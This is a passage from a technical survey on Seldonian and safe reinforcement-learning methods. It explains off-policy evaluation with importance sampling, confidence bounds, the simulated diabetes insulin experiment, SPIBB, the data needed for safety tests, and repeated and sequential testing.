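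The guarantee of a strictly Seldonian algorithm is supported mainly by its proof, so a replication would mainly check the code. Experimental evidence matters more for quasi-Seldonian algorithms because their guarantees are only approximate. The experiments on real records took training and test data from the same data set, which assumes that a model will be used on the same population it was trained on. More experiments of this kind would not test that assumption.

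## How can a decision policy be certified before it is used?

Some systems make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the ones that follow. An insulin calculator recommends a dose before every meal, and the dose at lunch affects the patient's blood sugar at dinner. A policy for such a task gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, where the state is the information available to the system at that moment. A history records the states, actions and rewards from one run of the policy, such as one day of insulin doses. Each reward is a number that scores one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards, rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's performance is its expected return over all the histories it might produce.

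Measuring a new policy's performance by running it can be dangerous, since a bad insulin policy could put the patient in a coma. The user usually has a log of histories from an older policy, called the behavior policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's performance from this log. If the user sets a floor on performance, the constraint function is g = floor − performance. The safety test uses a lower confidence bound on performance, and the new policy passes if that bound is at or above the floor.

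### Reweighting old histories

RobinHood, the bandit algorithm in the previous section, reweights single decisions. Importance sampling does the same for whole histories. The probability of a history h is a product in which the environment's probabilities alternate with the policy's:

Pr(h | π) = Pr(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × Pr(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The environment's probabilities are unknown, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one divides the new policy's product by the old one's. What remains is the importance weight:

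w(h) = Pr(h | new) / Pr(h | old) = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ).

Each history gives the estimate w(h)R(h), where R(h) is its return. The expected value of this estimate under the old policy is

Σ Pr(h | old) × [ Pr(h | new) / Pr(h | old) ] × R(h) = Σ Pr(h | new) × R(h),

summed over all histories. The right-hand side is the new policy's performance, so the estimate is unbiased.

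Suppose a website shows each visitor two advertisements in turn, choosing A or B with equal probability each time. A new policy would choose A 90% of the time.

| History | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 25% | 81% | 3.24 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 25% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| B, A | 25% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| B, B | 25% | 1% | 0.04 | 0 |

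The old policy's performance is 0.225. The average weighted return is (3.24 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.441, which is exactly what the new policy would achieve.

The derivation depends on two conditions. One is that the user knows how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action. Software can log these probabilities, but a doctor who chooses treatments by judgment doesn't record them. If the doctor also reacted to something missing from the record, such as how ill the patient looked, the environment's terms no longer cancel. Users can estimate missing probabilities from the data. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating them from the same histories used to evaluate the new policy often gives a smaller average error than using the true ones. But the proofs below assume the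 true probabilities, and a smaller average error does not by itself provide a confidence bound.

The other condition is that every action the new policy might take had some chance of occurring under the old one. If the website had always shown A, the log would contain nothing about B. Every history would have a weight of 0.81, and the estimate would be 0.405 instead of 0.441. This error is safe because the missing histories count as having a return of zero, the worst possible, so a lower bound on performance stays valid. If the user reweighted a measure of harm instead, the missing histories would count as harmless and the estimate would understate the harm.

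### A lower bound despite enormous weights

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned these estimates into a lower confidence bound. This was difficult because the estimates can have a wide range. If an action is rare under the old policy and common under the new one, its ratio is large, and the weight is the product of these ratios over all the steps.

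One test used 100,000 histories of 20 steps each from mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. Because that range is so wide, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound too loose to be useful.

| Method | 95% lower bound on performance |
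|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The last method replaces each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a threshold. This can only lower the mean, so any valid lower bound on the mean of Y also holds for the mean of X. The values of Y lie between 0 and c, so c replaces the far larger original range in the empirical Bernstein bound. With c = 100, the bound's range term, 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)), is about 0.009, compared with about 130,000 without truncation. A smaller c shrinks this term but also lowers the mean of Y, and in this example the best threshold was around 100. The proof requires c to be fixed in advance, so the method uses one-twentieth of the histories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues call their way of choosing c ad hoc, and Gaffke's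 bound would not need a threshold.

The paper's other experiment used a simulator that Adobe trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. After 2 million histories, the lower bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to certify that it was better, and after 5 million the bound was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million histories. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could realistically collect 2 million histories, but no hospital could collect that many for one treatment decision.

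### From evaluating a policy to improving one

A lower bound is a way to check whether one given policy is good enough. High-confidence policy improvement, published the same year, added a search for a policy worth testing, which made it the first Seldonian algorithm. It uses a fifth of the histories to select a candidate policy and the rest for the safety test.

To keep the search from settling on a policy that only looks good by chance, Thomas and colleagues let the candidate move only part of the way from the initial policy π₀:

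α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s).

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the candidate must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation on the candidate data. In mountain car, this let the strict version find an improvement with 400 histories instead of 900.

In a comparison of the truncated bound, Student's t-test and a bootstrap that corrects for skew, the bootstrap needed the least data, as few as 50 histories, and the truncated bound needed the most. The t-test and the bootstrap are approximate, but they are less risky here than they were for rare harms. Weighted returns have a long upper tail, so a typical sample misses the few enormous values and underestimates the mean, which makes a lower bound too cautious. In a simulation with a similarly skewed distribution, the t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and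 approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%. The truncated bound is so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 trials.

The paper also described a version that repeats the process, collecting new histories with each policy it accepts. In experiments, this version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in a small grid world or the advertising problem. However, the variant tested reused old test data in later tests, even though those data had already influenced which policies it proposed, so its strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting bias small compared with the benefit of larger test sets.

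When policies are updated repeatedly, the user must also choose what to compare each new policy with. The experiments kept the floor at an estimate of the initial policy's performance. A user could instead compare each policy with the previous one, but *TAME* shows that losses can then accumulate from step to step when there are several objectives.

### The cost of a long horizon

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. Each time the recorded action matches the new policy's choice, the weight doubles. It becomes zero at the first mismatch and stays there. After 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 in about one history in a million and zero in all the others.

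The estimate is still unbiased, but it is useless. With a million histories, there is a 39% chance that none of them match, which makes the estimate zero. If one matches and has the maximum return of 1, the estimate is 1.05, which no policy can achieve. Truncation doesn't help. A threshold of 100 would keep the lower bound valid, but it would reduce the average weight from 1 to 0.0001, and the bound would fall with it.

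*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". It gets worse the further the new policy departs from the old one. If the new policy chose one action 60% of the time and the other 40%, the variance of the weight would be only 1.2 after 20 steps, compared with about a million for the deterministic policy. It would be about 50 after 100 steps and 2,500 after 200. Small changes to a policy are therefore much easier to certify than large ones, but they too become hard to certify when the sequence is long.

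A common refinement, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, surprisingly, this does not always reduce the variance, and derives conditions under which it does.

### The diabetes experiment

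In the best-known test of a Seldonian policy, the 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues applied a reinforcement learning algorithm to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. People with this disease inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from getting too high. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

The policy was a bolus calculator, a formula for the dose before a meal:

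dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrates in the meal) / CR.

The target was 108 mg/dL, and someone must tune CF and CR for each patient. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, a patient whose blood sugar is 208 and who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates would inject 8 + 6 = 14 units. A lower CR means more insulin for the same meal.

The experiment assumed that a physician had set a range for each number, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day's calculator used a random pair from these ranges, and the simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times. The algorithm then searched 27 regions, each covering a quarter of the original area, for one from which to draw future pairs.

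The objective penalized every minute of the day by the squared distance of the patient's blood sugar from 108, with double weight for readings below it. The constraint looked only at the low readings:

g(θ) = (average low-sugar penalty under θ) − (average low-sugar penalty under the initial policy).

A new policy was therefore unacceptable if it increased the prevalence of low blood sugar for this patient. δ was 5%. The baseline algorithm had the same data, the same 27 options and the same objective, but no constraint.

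Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year. The baseline often proposed policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it sometimes found a new policy after one month of data and always did after about five months. Zero failures in 200 independent trials gives an exact binomial upper bound of 1.5% on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence.

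At around 75 days, the baseline's failure rate dropped below 5%, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee caused little delay, because the algorithm started to act about as soon as it was safe to do so. The algorithm provided protection during the first two months, when the baseline was most dangerous, by mostly leaving the physician's settings unchanged.

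The constraint did not cover high blood sugar, and both algorithms slightly increased the time patients spent with it. When the researchers constrained that time instead, the Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in every trial. This was correct because each of the 27 options either increased the time with high blood sugar or worsened the objective. With a different initial range that caused both low and high blood sugar, the algorithm reduced both. The results were similar for all ten simulated adults in the software, but these extra experiments had only 32 trials per setting, so the failure rate could still be 8.9% even if no trial failed.

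### Why the experiment needed so little data

The diabetes experiment needed only a few months of data, compared with 2 million histories in the advertising experiment, mainly because it avoided the horizon problem. The calculator drew its pair of numbers at random once a day, and the formula determined the doses from there. The weight is therefore a single ratio instead of a product over all the day's doses. A candidate region covers a quarter of the original area, so the ratio is 4 for days whose pair fell inside the region and 0 for the rest. The algorithm's version of importance sampling here amounts to averaging the days that fell inside.

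The test also used a control variate to make its estimate more precise. The algorithm predicted each day's outcome with a model of a different but similar patient, then subtracted the random variation that the model explained. A bad model makes this correction less useful but does not bias the estimate. This model would have been a poor basis for choosing treatment, because its best settings would have caused frequent hypoglycemia in the real subject of the experiment. Without the model, the algorithm made mistakes more often, though still well below 5% of the time.

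Because there were only 27 options, the algorithm tested them all on the same days instead of splitting its data. It divided δ among 28 bounds, one for each option and one for the initial policy. It used Student's t, so it is quasi-Seldonian. After one month, only seven or eight days are relevant to each option, which is very few for a t-test with an error probability of 0.18%. The low-sugar penalties also have a long tail on the harmful side, where the t-test is least reliable. The absence of failures is reassuring for this simulator, but the t-test alone would not justify the same confidence with a patient whose severe episodes are rarer.

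### The limits of a simulator

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal trials before clinical testing. It does not replace trials in people, and Thomas and colleagues say that nobody should use their policies in practice as they stand. Their calculator ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, which modern calculators account for, and their experiment left out exercise, which can strongly affect blood sugar.

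The simulated patient stayed the same between producing the data and receiving the new policy, but a real patient's metabolism may change in that time. A later section covers this problem. The test also treats days as independent, although exercise or hypoglycemia on one day can affect a real patient the next.

The researchers simulated the effects of many settings before choosing the initial ranges, so they knew that the ranges contained both dangerous and nearly optimal values. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm can distinguish the two, but it gives little evidence of how often a physician's real starting point would leave room for improvement. Learning also required a different random setting each day, including some that cause frequent hypoglycemia. The guarantee compares the new policy with this randomized one and offers no protection while the data are being collected. A physician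 who would otherwise have used one good setting throughout might reasonably object to the comparison.

### Tighter bounds from stronger assumptions

No statistical method can determine the return of an untried sequence of 20 actions if the outcome might depend on the exact sequence. Methods that do better than importance sampling over long horizons assume that the environment has some structure that lets experience from one history carry over to others.

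The most direct approach is to learn a model of the environment and run the new policy inside it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, did this for many resampled versions of the data and took the 5th percentile of the simulated performances as the lower bound. In mountain car and a task where an agent steers around cliffs, their bounds approached the true performance with much less data than bounds based on importance sampling needed. The error rates were close to or below the permitted 5%, except with as few as two histories. The approach also works when the new policy is deterministic or the old policy's probabilities are unknown.

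The method's weakness is that an inaccurate model can make the bound wrong. When Hanna and colleagues used a type of model that could not represent the cliff task correctly, the bound settled at the wrong value, and more data did not correct it. In that experiment the bound was too low, an error that can cause good policies to be rejected but does not let bad ones through. A model that erred in the other direction would lead to bad policies being certified. Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on the error, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

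A doubly robust estimate combines a model's predictions with importance weights that correct their errors, in the way the diabetes experiment used its control variate. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version whose mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. Hanna and colleagues combined it with the bootstrap and recommend it when the quality of the model is uncertain. With few histories, this estimate is biased toward the old policy's performance. That would be a problem for evaluation in general, but it is harmless when deciding whether to replace the old policy, because the estimate for a worse policy still tends to stay below the old policy's performance.

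The bias comes from self-normalized weights, which divide the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories. This makes the estimate a weighted average of observed returns, so it can never exceed the largest of them, as the figure of 1.05 did above. But it also makes the estimate biased. With a single history, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the old policy obtained. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) constructed a lower bound that allows for this bias and found it tighter than its main competitors. The bound applies only to contextual bandits, where each history consists of one decision.

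Marginalized weights avoid multiplying action ratios over time. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* weights each visit to a state by how much more often the new policy visits that state than the old one does, and multiplies this by the ratio for the action taken there. If the new policy visits a state 20% of the time and the old one 5%, and the new policy is twice as likely to take that action, the weight is 4 × 2 = 8, whether the history lasts 20 steps or 2,000. This works only if the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future (the Markov property). The new policy's visit frequencies are also unknown, so the method has to estimate the visit ratios from data, and errors in those estimates can make the result too high or too low.

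*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) replaces weights with the value function, which gives the expected future return after taking each action in each state. For a correct value function, the value now must equal the reward plus the expected value at the next step. The method considers all the functions that satisfy this equation on the data to within statistical error, and takes the lowest performance that any of them implies as the lower bound. It excludes wildly irregular functions by limiting their complexity, which it measures with a mathematical tool called a kernel. The bound is valid if the true value function falls within this limit, which the user has to assume.

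| Method | How it gets a tighter bound | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping with a model | Simulates the new policy | The model can represent the environment, and the sample is representative |
| Self-normalized weights | Keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns | One decision per history, for the 2020 bound |
| Marginalized weights | Replaces the product over time | The Markov property, and accurate estimates of state frequencies |
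| Kernel Bellman bounds | Uses no weights | The Markov property, and a value function of limited complexity |

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

All these methods evaluate a policy after someone has proposed it. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) instead restricted which policies the search can produce. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. For the other actions, SPIBB chooses the probabilities that perform best in a model learned from the data.

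The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the old one's. Unlike high-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB thus allows for a small loss. *More for Less* (2023) gives the threshold that the proof requires for a chosen ζ:

N = 32 V² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ),

where V is the largest possible value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For a grid of 16 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 5% and a tolerated loss of a tenth of V, the formula requires about 24 million observations of an action in a state before the algorithm may change how often it takes that action.

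Users therefore set a much lower threshold by hand, and the theorem then guarantees very little. SPIBB may still work well, but the evidence for this is experimental. A relaxed variant lets the new policy take rarely tried actions less often than the old policy did, but never more often. According to *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), this variant has no proof of safety but performed better in benchmarks.

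SPIBB also needs the old policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extended it to cases where the user has to estimate them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) reports that performance deteriorates significantly in such cases. The 2024 paper's method changes the policy only at a few points where the data strongly support a change, and leaves the other decisions to the existing decision-maker. A clinician can review a short list of changes much more easily than a policy that differs slightly everywhere.

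A Seldonian algorithm can constrain any behavior the user can score, whereas the basic form of SPIBB protects only the return. *TAME* describes a 2021 extension that protects each of several returns, because a constraint on their weighted sum would let one fall while another rises. In the diabetes problem, this extension could treat low and high blood sugar as separate returns.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

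Progress has been clearest for single decisions. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes betting-based bounds, published in 2024, that remain valid without a known limit on the importance weights and allow the old policy to change while the data come in. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses bounds from the same work, with truncated doubly robust estimates, to find the best of several policies. These bounds are now the strongest choice for a user with one decision per person and logged probabilities, because they do everything the 2015 bound does for such data and also permit continuous monitoring.

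*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the truncated lower bound as a safety certificate, but it also describes a 2024 method that smooths large weights with a logarithm. The method's bounds hold for both selecting and evaluating a policy, so a user doesn't need to reserve separate data for the test.

Some recent methods bound the improvement over the old policy directly instead of comparing performance with a fixed floor. Wherever the two policies make the same choice, the difference is zero and adds no noise. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses this property by letting a policy abstain when the evidence is weak and defaulting to the old policy's decision. It then tests the combined policy on separate data, as high-confidence policy improvement does. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule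 to choosing how many answers a language model should generate before keeping the best one. It switches from one answer to several only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, which would make it quasi-Seldonian.

There has been no comparable advance for long sequences. *PERRY* (2025) constructs confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic histories, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data that SPIBB needs when the user knows something about the environment's structure. Both use information from outside the log. Without such information, a user can shorten the sequence, as the diabetes experiment did by randomizing once a day, or propose a policy close to the old one.

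## How much data is needed, and how often is no model returned?

The experiments in the last section needed anything from a few months of data to 2 million histories. When a constraint limits a simple rate, such as the hospital's false-alarm rate, the user can estimate the required number of records before collecting any.

### Common harms

With Hoeffding's inequality, a model passes the safety test if its observed rate plus √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) is at or below the limit, where n is the number of test records. Call the distance between the observed rate and the limit the headroom. The model then passes if

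n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 × headroom²).

If a classifier has an observed false-alarm rate of 8% and the limit is 10%, its headroom is 2 percentage points. At δ = 5%, it needs 2.996 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 3,750 test records.

| Headroom | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 937 | 1,440 | 2,159 |
| 2 points | 3,745 | 5,757 | 8,635 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |

Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% makes the guarantee fifty times stricter but only a little more than doubles the data needed, because the formula uses the logarithm of δ. Halving the headroom quadruples the data needed. A user with too little data therefore gains little by accepting a larger δ, and much more by loosening the limit or choosing a model that stays further inside it.

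Only the records that the constraint covers count toward n. If the limit applies to a group that makes up 5% of patients, the hospital needs about 75,000 test records to get 3,750 from that group, and 125,000 records in all if it uses 60% of its data for testing. It could collect far fewer records by recruiting patients from the group directly, as long as they are a random sample of the group.

The formula also uses the observed rate, which varies by chance. A classifier with a true rate of 8% will show a higher rate about half the time, so with 3,745 records it fails about half the time. It needs about 6,200 records to have a 90% chance of passing. The exact binomial bound needs only about 650 records to certify an observed rate of 8%, and about 1,800 to give a classifier with a true rate of 8% a 90% chance of passing.

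### Rare harms

Hoeffding's formula requires impractically large samples when the harm is rare. The hospital's other constraint allowed the classifier to miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumors. Its headroom can't exceed 0.1 percentage points, so even a classifier that missed none would have to be tested on 1.5 million malignant tumors.

The exact bound needs about 3,000. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of missing none of n malignant tumors, and this probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995. In general, a model with no violations passes if

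n ≥ ln(1/δ) / limit, approximately.

A limit ten times stricter thus takes ten times as much data, not a hundred times.

However, most acceptable classifiers will miss some tumors. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would classify 2,995 tumors without a miss only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must be tested on about 25,500 tumors, in which the exact bound allows 17 misses. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.01% needs only about 4,750 tumors for the same chance, with one miss allowed. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on how safe the available models are, which the user may not know in advance.

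### Dividing the data

Testing a given candidate on more records improves its chance of passing, but with diminishing returns. If the hospital used 90% of its 5,000 records for the safety test instead of 60%, Hoeffding's margin would narrow by less than a fifth, from 2.2 to 1.8 points, while the data for candidate selection would fall by three-quarters, from 2,000 records to 500. This could be worthwhile for a straight line, which needs few records to fit, but probably not for a neural network.

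The Seldonian Toolkit includes a routine, *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch*, that chooses how to split the data into candidate and safety sets. It resamples the candidate data to imitate splits of different sizes, runs the algorithm on them, and estimates how often the result would pass the safety test. It looks for the split most likely to return a model, which may not be the split that gives the most accurate model. The guarantee still holds if the routine never uses the records in the final safety test.

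### Solution rates in worked examples

Since even an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian, only experiments show how often a particular one returns a model.

Thomas and colleagues measured this for the résumé example, with a tolerated gap of 0.1. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* predicts credit risk from the German loan data, and the toolkit's *Example* on facial recognition trains a neural network to tell men's faces from women's. UMass' *Plotting* fits a line to synthetic data under two artificial constraints that require a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0.

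| Example | Most data tried | Constraint | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé scores, Hoeffding (NDLR) | 1,000,000 | Gap in average errors at most 0.1 | Above 50% from about 300,000 records |
| Résumé scores, Student's t (QNDLR) | 1,000,000 | The same | Above 50% from about 10,000 records |
| Loans | 1,000 | Ratio of men's and women's high-risk rates at least 0.9 | Never reaches 100% |
| Faces | 23,700 | Ratio of accuracies at least 0.8 | 0% up to about 64 images, 100% from about 10,000 |
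| Synthetic regression | 65,536 | Mean squared error from 1.25 to 2.0 | Levels off near 80% |

The first two rows show how much data a strict guarantee needs when the designer uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound a quantity with a wide range. If the experiment used the range in the published pseudocode, which is half as wide as it should be, a valid version of NDLR would need about four times as many records.

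In the face example, the network probably needed most of the 10,000 images to learn to classify both men and women well. If a network were 85% accurate for both, the safety test could confirm the constraint using Student's t with fewer than 100 test images of each. The constrained network was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the same network trained without the constraint.

The Toolkit's two experiments found no violations among the models that the Seldonian algorithm returned. The loan experiment used only 50 runs per data size and the face experiment only 40, too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 5%. Both also tested each model on the same records that its training data was drawn from.

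The last row is puzzling because acceptable lines existed and the largest data sets were more than big enough to certify one. The cause seems to be candidate selection. Minimizing the squared error pushes it toward the lower limit of 1.25, so the search picks a line predicted to only just pass. The prediction includes twice the test's margin, leaving one margin to absorb chance errors in the two parts of the data. As the data grow, the margin and the errors shrink at the same rate, so the chance of passing stays the same.

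A normal approximation supports this explanation. At δ = 10%, the margin is 1.28 standard errors of the test's estimate. With 40% of the data for candidate selection and 60% for the test, the combined standard error of the two estimates is √(1 + 60/40) = 1.58 times that of the test's estimate alone. The line therefore passes if a standard normal variable is below 1.28 / 1.58 = 0.81, which happens 79% of the time.

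UMass leaves open whether the solution rate would eventually reach 100%, but this calculation suggests it would not. A designer could fix the problem by making the search stay a small, constant distance inside the limit, which would slightly reduce performance. Giving candidate selection 80% of the data would also raise the rate, to about 87%, because the search could then predict the test's result more reliably.

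### Finding out why a run failed

A "No Solution Found" (NSF) result looks the same whatever caused it, but the Seldonian Toolkit's log of candidate selection can help identify the cause, because it records whether the search found any model predicted to pass the safety test. If it found none, the Toolkit's suggested remedy is to run the search for longer or change its settings. Changing the search can help. In the Toolkit's *Tutorial E*, which repeats the student-grade experiments, a gradient-based search reached a 100% solution rate with slightly fewer records than the 2019 algorithm needed.

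If the algorithm keeps returning NSF, the user can train on growing fractions of the data and plot the solution rate. A rate that is still rising at the full sample size suggests that more data would help. If the rate stays at zero, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy or may need far more data. Thomas and colleagues could tell that NSF was the right answer for their constraint on high blood sugar only because they could run all 27 options in the simulator.

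Users should do this troubleshooting on the candidate data or an older data set. The Toolkit's experiments resample the whole data set, including the records reserved for the safety test, so a user who changes the model after seeing the results needs new test data.

### When a returned model is probably bad

As noted in the first section, δ does not limit the share of bad models among those returned. In the extreme case, where no acceptable model exists, a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5% may still return a model in up to 5% of runs, and all of those models are unacceptable. A user who gets one cannot tell from the output that it is unacceptable.

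The same problem arises in milder form when good candidates are rare. Suppose 100 hospitals run the algorithm with δ = 5%, 10 of them have an acceptable candidate, and the test passes 80% of acceptable candidates. On average, it approves 8 good classifiers and up to 4.5 bad ones, so as many as 36% of the classifiers in use could be bad. With δ = 0.1%, the expected number of bad ones would be at most 0.09, or about 1% of those in use. Keeping the same chance of approving a good classifier would take only two to three times as much test data.

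These figures assume that every bad candidate is just over the limit, where the test is most likely to approve it. With the exact bound and 4,000 test records, a classifier just above the 10% limit passes about 5% of the time. One with a true rate of 10.5% passes less than 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 11% passes about once in 10,000 tries. A test of this size therefore approves serious violations much less often than δ allows.

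Reports of experiments can confuse the probability that a returned model is unsafe with the probability that a run returns an unsafe model. The Seldonian Toolkit first defines the failure rate as the share of violations among runs that returned a model, but later counts runs that return No Solution Found (NSF) as safe. If 100 runs return 10 models and 4 of those violate the constraint, the failure rate is 40% under the first definition and 4% under the second, which is the only one the guarantee covers.

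### Trying again after NSF

A user who gets NSF may train another model and test it on new data. Each test is still valid, but the total risk of returning a bad model grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of returning a bad model, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Reusing the same test data invalidates the original proof, and the total risk over ten attempts can reach 50%. This limit holds only if the user learns nothing from each test except that the candidate failed, because the next model then depends only on the user's plan and the candidate data. If the user also sees the upper bound's value or which records caused violations, the next candidate can be fitted to chance features of the test data, and the risk can exceed 50%.

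The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. If δ is 5%, a user who plans ten attempts can test each at 0.5%, which with Hoeffding's inequality takes 77% more test data than a single test at 5%. A user who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can use δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on, because these shares never add up to more than δ. The tenth attempt then needs 3.3 times as much data as a single test at 5%. Dividing δ works with new test data, and with reused data if the user sees only whether each candidate passed.

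If the user fixes the order of the candidates beforehand, they don't need to divide δ. The user lists the candidates from most cautious to boldest, tests each in turn at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and returns the last one that passed. The algorithm can return a bad model only if the first bad model on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Prinster and colleagues also search from cautious to bold, but they limit the average loss instead. The NeurIPS tutorial *From Tuning to Guarantees*, which is about choosing a model's settings by statistical testing, covers several other ways to test many candidates while limiting the total risk.

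### Collecting more data for the same model

Sometimes the hospital would rather keep its classifier and test it on more records. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because their error rates hold only for a sample size fixed in advance (*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, 2020). Suppose the hospital computed the exact bound after every 400 records, up to 4,000, and stopped as soon as the classifier passed. A classifier just over the limit would then pass about three times as often as δ allows.

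The betting method described earlier avoids this problem. Statisticians call the gambler's winnings an e-value, and the monograph *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* covers how to use e-values when continuing an experiment after seeing its results. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) gives the rule for data that arrive in blocks. The user multiplies the e-values of all completed blocks and rejects the hypothesis (here, that the classifier is unacceptable) once the product exceeds 1/δ.

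At δ = 5%, the product has to exceed 20. If the hospital's first 2,000 records multiply the gambler's dollar by 8, the classifier doesn't pass yet. If the next 2,000 multiply that by 3, the gambler has $24 and the classifier passes. The gambler may use the first 2,000 records to decide how to bet on the next 2,000. But if the hospital retrains the classifier, the gambler has to start again with one dollar, and the new test needs its own share of δ.

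This flexibility doesn't necessarily require much more data. For a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 8%, a gambler who bets optimally for that rate reaches 20 dollars after about 1,260 records on average, though about one run in six takes more than 2,000. The exact test, with its sample size fixed in advance, needed 1,800 records for a 90% chance of passing. The hospital doesn't know the true rate, so its gambler has to learn how to bet as it goes, which takes more data.

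Sequential tests can also compare groups. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) found that, with a well-chosen prior, a sequential test of whether two rates are equal can compete with classical tests that don't allow early stopping. The 2022 paper extended the method to hypotheses other than equality, which are needed for a fairness constraint that tolerates a gap of, say, 10 percentage points.

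Repeated looks at the data can also cause problems for Bayesian methods. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that Bayes factors (a Bayesian measure of evidence) are unaffected by the choice of stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

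## Do the guarantees survive a change in the population or the environment?

A safety test shows that a model is acceptable for the population the test data came from. The guarantee does not extend to a different population, even one that differs only in how common each group is.

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of 10% in group A and 30% in group B, and the user accepts an overall rate of at most 15%. In the test data, 80% of the people who did not reoffend belong to group A, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, which is within the limit. If a court uses the tool in a city where non-reoffenders are split equally between the groups, the overall rate rises to 20%, even though the rate in each group is the same as before. Collecting more of the original data would not reveal this increase, because it would only make the 14% estimate more precise.

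Some constraints don't depend on how large the groups are. One is a limit of 15% on each group separately, although this tool would fail it because of group B. Another is a limit on the gap between two groups' rates, but that gap can widen when the distribution of some other attribute changes. For example, if the tool makes more errors about young women than about young men, the gap between women and men can grow as the population gets younger.

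### Reweighting the test data

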